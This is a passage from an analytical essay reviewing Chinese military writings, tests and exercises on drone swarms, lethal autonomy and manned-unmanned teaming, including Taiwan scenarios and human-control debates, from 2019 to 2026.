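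Several writers called for international rules, usually without saying what the rules should contain. In October 2019, Yuan Yi went further than most, suggesting that a major power should be the first to promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively. The Chinese government took a narrower position in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, favouring a ban only on weapons that operate without any human control. By Pollpeter and Kerrigan's reading, such a ban would not cover most autonomous weapons.

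### Autonomy and killing

Chen and Stewart found that their sources stress autonomy only for non-lethal tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 article on swarms, which describes autonomous drones carrying out saturation attacks. One possible explanation is that the drones would find their own routes, avoid collisions and share information, but a person would approve the attack.

In a saturation attack, however, that approval leaves much undecided. Suppose a commander sends 60 drones against six ships, ten to each, and the defenders shoot down 20. If most of the losses fall on two of the groups, the surviving drones have to redistribute themselves or let two of the ships escape. A drone that switches ships changes what will be destroyed, and no human approves the switch. This could be described as working out the details of an attack the commander had already approved on all six ships,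 or equally as a machine making a lethal decision. The commander's approval settles even less if the drones are to attack any ship they find in an area.

The newspapers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample also contain plain descriptions of lethal autonomy. Dong Wei and Gao Kai describe weapons that carry out strikes by themselves, and Lu Zhisheng wrote in the *PLA Daily* in October 2018 that unmanned systems would detect targets and launch operations independently. So Chen and Stewart's finding probably describes what their sources emphasise, and it should not be read as a PLA rule against autonomous killing. An engineer who writes about formation flying has little reason to discuss who authorises a strike, and navigation is also the easier problem to solve.

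### The tests of 2020 and 2021

In 2020 a Chinese test launched 200 drones. A launch on this scale is evidence about hardware, because the launching equipment has to work repeatedly, the engines have to start, and the drones have to get clear of one another in the air. The saturation attacks that PLA writers had in mind require getting many drones up quickly, and the test suggests that Chinese engineers had made progress with this.

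It is much weaker evidence of a swarm in the strict sense. Two hundred drones can follow routes programmed beforehand or take their instructions from one computer on the ground. A successful launch also doesn't show that the drones could find a target, divide it among themselves or hit it while an enemy jammed them. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, warned that outsiders could hardly judge how sophisticated China's supposedly autonomous weapons were, and thought the advances so far had built on existing strengths in unmanned systems and missiles. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), which reviewed Chinese writings from 2019 to 2024, concluded that China had largely lagged behind the leading military powers in research on autonomous swarms.

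The 40 to 50 quadcopters shown in an exercise in July 2021 were fewer and simpler. Quadcopters are easier to fly in formation than fixed-wing drones, and they usually have short range and small payloads. But the people running an exercise have to fit the drones into a larger plan, which a launch test does not require. The exercise is a modest sign that the PLA had begun to deal with the lack of training its writers complained about in 2018.

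Observers could not tell from the footage how the quadcopters coordinated. A group of 40 might use any of Scharre's four methods, or it might be a pseudo-swarm, with a separate operator for each drone. To tell these apart, an observer would need to see what happened after someone cut the link to the ground, removed several drones or moved the target.

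## 2023 to 2026: theories of winning, and what the PLA has fielded

In October 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's 20th Congress that the PLA should "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces". Five years earlier he had asked for military intelligentization in general. Now he named the forces he wanted. The navy's newspaper, *People's Navy*, published a series of articles to explain the instruction to sailors, among them Zhao and Su's *Dominating the Battlefield*, which appeared in English in 2024. In the first two issues of *China Military Science* for 2023, Hua Ji and Wang Jun discussed how a force wins with such weapons. (Chen and Stewart's English summaries are again the source for both articles.)

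### Three stages and an ambush

Hua Ji describes three stages of unmanned warfare. People first operate the machines, then fight alongside them, and finally let them operate autonomously. These stages resemble Li Jiafu's degrees of human control, put in chronological order. The sequence is too simple, because machines become autonomous one task at a time. A drone that can fly itself home may still be unable to identify a target, so one force could be in all three stages at once.

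Other PLA writers of the time thought the machines were barely ready for the middle stage. An April 2023 article on manned-unmanned teaming in the newspaper *PLA Daily* described unmanned platforms as weak in performance and low in autonomy. Their makers had also followed separate technical standards, which made them hard to put in formation with crewed platforms of the same type. To be useful partners, unmanned ground vehicles would have to match the speed of crewed ones and cross the same terrain. Drones would need roughly the speed, altitude and tolerance for hard turns of the aircraft they accompany. They would also have to hold formation and avoid threats without constant steering, and a drone that can do all this is unlikely to be cheap.

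Hua Ji also describes, only as a concept, an ambush by small drones hidden near the target in advance. Starting close solves the problem of range and leaves the defender little warning. But the drones have to stay hidden and charged, perhaps for weeks, and they need a signal to attack. A radio link could give them away, but without one they have to recognise the moment and the target by themselves. Ukraine carried out an attack of this general kind in June 2025, releasing small drones from lorries near Russian air bases, so the concept is at least practicable against an unprepared enemy.

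### Command posts, morale and money

Wang Jun writes about land warfare, particularly strikes on command posts and the effect of unmanned attacks on enemy morale. Targeting command posts follows from the PLA's theory of operational systems, but the effect of destroying one depends on how the enemy organises command. An army that spreads its staff over several small posts, or lets junior officers act without orders, loses much less when one post is destroyed. The PLA is also vulnerable to such strikes, especially if its command is as centralised as some American analysts believe.

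Claims about morale are harder to test. Soldiers under constant attack by machines may well lose heart, particularly if they cannot hurt anyone in return. They may also get used to the attacks or learn which drones are dangerous.

Chen and Stewart's endnotes contain two more claims from the journal in 2023: that swarms cost too much, and that there had been "breakthroughs" in swarm tactics. Both could be true, since researchers can work out how to coordinate a swarm long before anyone can afford the drones in quantity. Without the original text, it is impossible to tell whether the breakthroughs took place in exercises, in simulations or on paper.

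Other Chinese writers were just as optimistic in 2023. CNA cites an article from that year in *Weapon*, a popular magazine sponsored by the state arms maker NORINCO, that called China's progress on swarms "quite encouraging" compared with America's. The article said the US Navy's plan for a drone mothership had failed because of bureaucracy and the difficulty of commanding drones from a ship.

Chinese spending on military drones was probably rising, but the available figures are weak estimates. CNA quotes financial analysts who, in a report on the drone maker Aerospace Rainbow, valued the market at about 6 billion yuan ($840 million) in 2023 and expected it to pass 10 billion yuan by the end of the five-year plan in 2025. They based this on the assumption that China spends the same share of its defence budget on drones as the United States does.

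### Lessons from other people's wars

According to CNA, Chinese writing on swarms before the war in Ukraine was mostly theoretical. The 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh had already supplied some examples. Azerbaijan converted old An-2 transport aircraft that it was willing to lose into drones and flew them towards Armenian positions. Armenian forces revealed their locations when they switched on their radars or opened fire. The drones needed no onboard intelligence for this tactic.

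Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave Chinese analysts far more material. One author in a government defence-industry magazine in 2023 called drones "indispensable" to both sides, but found that larger ones were easy targets without jamming equipment and other protection, and that small and medium ones were hard to fit into existing combat systems. The author wanted the PLA to practise drone attack and defence regularly, devise new training for crewed and uncrewed units, and study swarms and electronic countermeasures. Most of this was already on the list of things the PLA lacked in 2018.

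Chinese authors often treat these wars as proof that swarms beat single drones, and CNA repeats the claim without much challenge. The examples don't support it very well, because they mostly describe many drones in use at once, with no sign that the drones coordinated. They are good evidence for the value of low cost and large numbers, but the case for coordinated swarms still rests largely on theory and tests.

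By 2026 PLA writers were treating the lesson about numbers as settled. Long Xingang and two co-authors wrote in the *PLA Daily* on 12 October that unmanned systems had carried out about 80 percent of strike tasks in Ukraine. They gave no source for the figure, and it does not measure how many of the drones acted autonomously. They also compared Iran's Shahed-136 drone, at $20,000 to $50,000, with the $4 million Patriot missile used against it. At those prices one missile costs as much as 80 to 200 drones. No defender can keep firing Patriots at Shaheds for long, though a shot may still be justified if the drone is heading for a radar worth many times more than the missile.

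The PLA has also considered how to defend against drones. Defense One (2024) describes plans to protect armoured vehicles with layered defences, including extra armour, systems that intercept incoming weapons, and jamming. Some PLA commentators proposed using a new 120 mm mortar to kill drone operators. In a May 2024 article that CNA summarises, Chinese researchers divided defence against a swarm by distance. The times in the table do not come from the researchers and assume a swarm flying at 150 kilometres an hour.

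| Distance from target | What the defender does | Time to cross the zone |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200 km | Tracks the swarm and shells its launch sites | Depends on the launch point |
| 200 to 50 km | Jams or deceives its links and fires air-defence missiles | 60 minutes |
| 50 to 5 km | Uses lasers, microwaves, guns and armed drones | 18 minutes |
| Less than 5 km | Adds smoke and false targets to close-range fire | 2 minutes |

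The defender has plenty of time if it sees the swarm early. Drones hidden near the target, as in Hua Ji's ambush, would start in one of the last two zones.

In July 2026 a contributor to the *PLA Daily* called for counter-drone training modelled on the PLA's old "three strikes, three defences". The phrase originally meant striking tanks, aircraft and airborne troops while defending against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It later came to mean striking stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and armed helicopters while defending against precision strikes, jamming and reconnaissance. Training on this model would make countering drones a basic skill for ordinary soldiers.

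*Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, describes the PLA as willing to develop unmanned systems based on what it observed of the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. ISW thinks institutional inertia could still give Taiwan the chance to learn faster, but concedes that the PLA's approach may prove better over time.

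### Swarms around Taiwan

Chinese authors have increasingly applied these lessons to Taiwan. CNA's central finding is that the PLA is developing autonomous swarms partly to solve the problem of how to invade or blockade the island. In 2020, authors from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology gave swarms a role in every phase of a landing. During the crossing, swarms would keep watch around the ships and deliver supplies. At the beach, they would lure enemy radars away from the main force, jam them and attack strongpoints. Afterwards, they would clear obstacles ahead of the troops and find targets for long-range weapons. The authors admitted that Chinese swarm research was still theoretical.

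Three years later, officers at the Dalian Naval Academy made more specific proposals. They noted that a ship's radar, which cannot see over the horizon, may miss a missile flying about ten metres above the water. A drone overhead could spot it earlier. They also wanted drones to scout the islands around Taiwan and jam its air-defence radars before an assault. For most of these jobs, a good sensor or jammer and a reliable link matter more than a swarm.

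In June 2024 a team led by Chen Huijie, a PLA engineer, published simulations of a blockade that used only unmanned weapons. The target was an unnamed island shaped roughly like Taiwan, with many air-defence launchers ashore and enemy ships and submarines nearby. Large drones watched from high altitude, smaller ones checked what those could not see clearly, armed drones attacked, and long-range missiles homed in on radars. Adding more or better drones did not always improve the result, but a large and varied enough force could control the island and the surrounding waters.

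The finding about variety is useful because it suggests that the PLA cannot rely on buying more of one cheap drone. The claim about control is less reliable, because a simulated enemy adapts only as much as its programmers allow, and because the team assumed that most air-defence missiles could not reach the drones flying above 20 kilometres, which favours the attacker.

### The argument in the PLA Daily

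The newest journal articles in Chen and Stewart's study date from 2023. The *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, shows how the wider discussion continued.

Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng described "unmanned precision destruction operations" in the newspaper on 29 October 2026. (This Wang Jun writes his name with a different character from the Wang Jun who wrote in the journal in 2023.) In these operations, unmanned weapons would attack command centres, air-defence sites and the enemy's capacity to keep fighting. Wang and Yan want a web with many routes from finding a target to hitting it, instead of a chain linking one sensor to one commander and one weapon. If the enemy destroys one drone or cuts one link, another takes over.

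To address the journal's complaint about cost, Wang and Yan propose that factories adapt commercial technology, assemble drones from modules, use 3D printing and remove everything not needed for scouting, jamming or attack. Commanders would then have to accept losses and send the drones where they would not send people. Yet Wang and Yan also want the drones to navigate by camera and terrain matching, so that they can work without outside navigation or communications. Each of these additions makes a drone harder to jam but also more expensive to replace.

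Wang and Yan also want swarms to depend less on orders from the rear and to do more of the judging, assigning and attacking of targets themselves. They are openly describing lethal autonomy, as Lu Zhisheng did in the same newspaper in 2018. They do not explain what a commander could still stop once the attack had begun.

Sheng Fei and two co-authors tried to answer that question on 12 November. They expect people to move from approving each step to supervising, and perhaps eventually to being outside the loop. Commanders would do most of their work in advance, by writing rules of engagement and setting the limits of each machine's authority. Many "micro decision centres" would then act within those rules. People would still design the rules and make the final judgement.

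Like Hua Ji, Sheng and colleagues see three stages, but theirs describe the whole operational system. In the first, AI improves parts of the existing system. In the second, the PLA has to reorganise command and units around AI. In the third, the system learns and adapts by itself. They insist that this does not mean removing people, and that more autonomy requires more supervision.

It is hard to see how a person outside the loop can also be the final judge. Sheng and colleagues propose points at which a human must review a decision, and a rule that hands the decision to a person when the machine's confidence is low. That rule would miss errors the machine makes with high confidence, which are what a good decoy or corrupted training data would produce. It also would not help a drone whose link to headquarters has been jammed. Sheng and colleagues do recognise that an error could spread quickly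 from one node to the rest of the network. Wu Minwen, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology whom CNA cites, had raised the related danger that an enemy could decipher a swarm's algorithms and exploit them. Wu recommended giving different parts of a large swarm different encryption.

In November 2026, Ukraine's Delta system prompted Chinese military discussion of whether officers at the front should make more of the decisions. Delta began as a digital map of the battlefield. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* explains that it grew from the bottom up into a set of programs that serves nearly the whole Ukrainian military, from soldiers at the front to senior commanders. A shared map can help a general control every platoon or help a lieutenant act alone. Sheng and colleagues would also move decisions outwards, but to machines following rules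 from above. The PLA may find it harder to give junior officers the same freedom.

Long and co-authors offer more reassurance that people remain in charge. They write in the newspaper that drones are not truly unmanned, since the weapon is at the front and people are behind it. Li Jiafu made almost the same remark in 2018, but as a criticism of drones that still needed pilots.

### What the PLA has shown it can do

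The evidence from exercises is more modest than the claims in the theory or the newspaper. In a December 2023 exercise, data from a drone reached J-16 fighters through a control tower. Being able to use what the drone had seen was valuable to the fighters and a step towards manned-unmanned teaming, but a loyal wingman would need a direct link to the fighter. A tower is also a fixed target, and its signals do not reach far over the horizon.

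That summer a documentary for the PLA's anniversary had shown other technology developed by PLA academies. *PLA unveils 'self-repairing' drone swarm, interactive AR tech* (Liu, 2023), a report for the state-run *Global Times*, described a swarm capable of "self-repair", presumably by regrouping after losses, and a system that let one infantry soldier control several unmanned aircraft or vehicles. Both would meet needs described in the journal. But a documentary about the academies' work is weak evidence that ordinary units had received either system.

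Larger drones were in more regular use. According to T2COM (2025), a US Army command, the PLA used the TB-001, a large long-endurance drone, alongside crewed systems in its Joint Sword exercise in 2024. It had also tested the FH-95 drone in swarm operations. In August 2026 the news site China.com described state television footage of an Army drone hitting a fast boat at sea with a missile. An operator from an Army brigade controlled the drone, so this was Li's "lone eagle", but it was new for an Army unit to strike at sea, which is normally the navy's job. The same month People's Daily Online described unmanned operations as a new way for the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based missiles, to get information about targets.

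Chen and Stewart concluded in *PLA Concepts of UAV Swarms and Manned/Unmanned Teaming* that the PLA had fully realised neither swarming nor manned/unmanned teaming. In the passage that FlightGlobal quotes, they judged swarm tactics more mature and more likely to appear in a war in the near future. They suggested that this was partly due to China's large research effort on swarms. It also helps that simple drones can be useful in a swarm, while a drone wingman has to keep up with a fighter and interpret its crew's instructions.

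Part of this picture is out of date, because Chen and Stewart published their verdict in April 2025 and CNA's October 2025 report covers writings only up to 2024. In March 2026 China showed a swarm system called Atlas, which makes it harder to regard Chinese swarms as mainly theoretical. Mass launches are not new, though, since CETC tested a vehicle that launched 48 fixed-wing drones in 2020. The important unknowns about Atlas are which units have it, how often they train with it and how well it works under jamming.

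Chen and Stewart's ranking of swarms above teaming has held up better, as has their view that neither is in full service. On 25 November 2026 Zhang Xicheng complained in the *PLA Daily* that some units had received new equipment but still planned and commanded in the old way. He wrote that without shared data and trained people, even advanced weapons were only technological ornaments. He wanted units to include manned-unmanned cooperation in all their training and test it against a real opponent, because equipment left in laboratories and on display stands would not become combat power.
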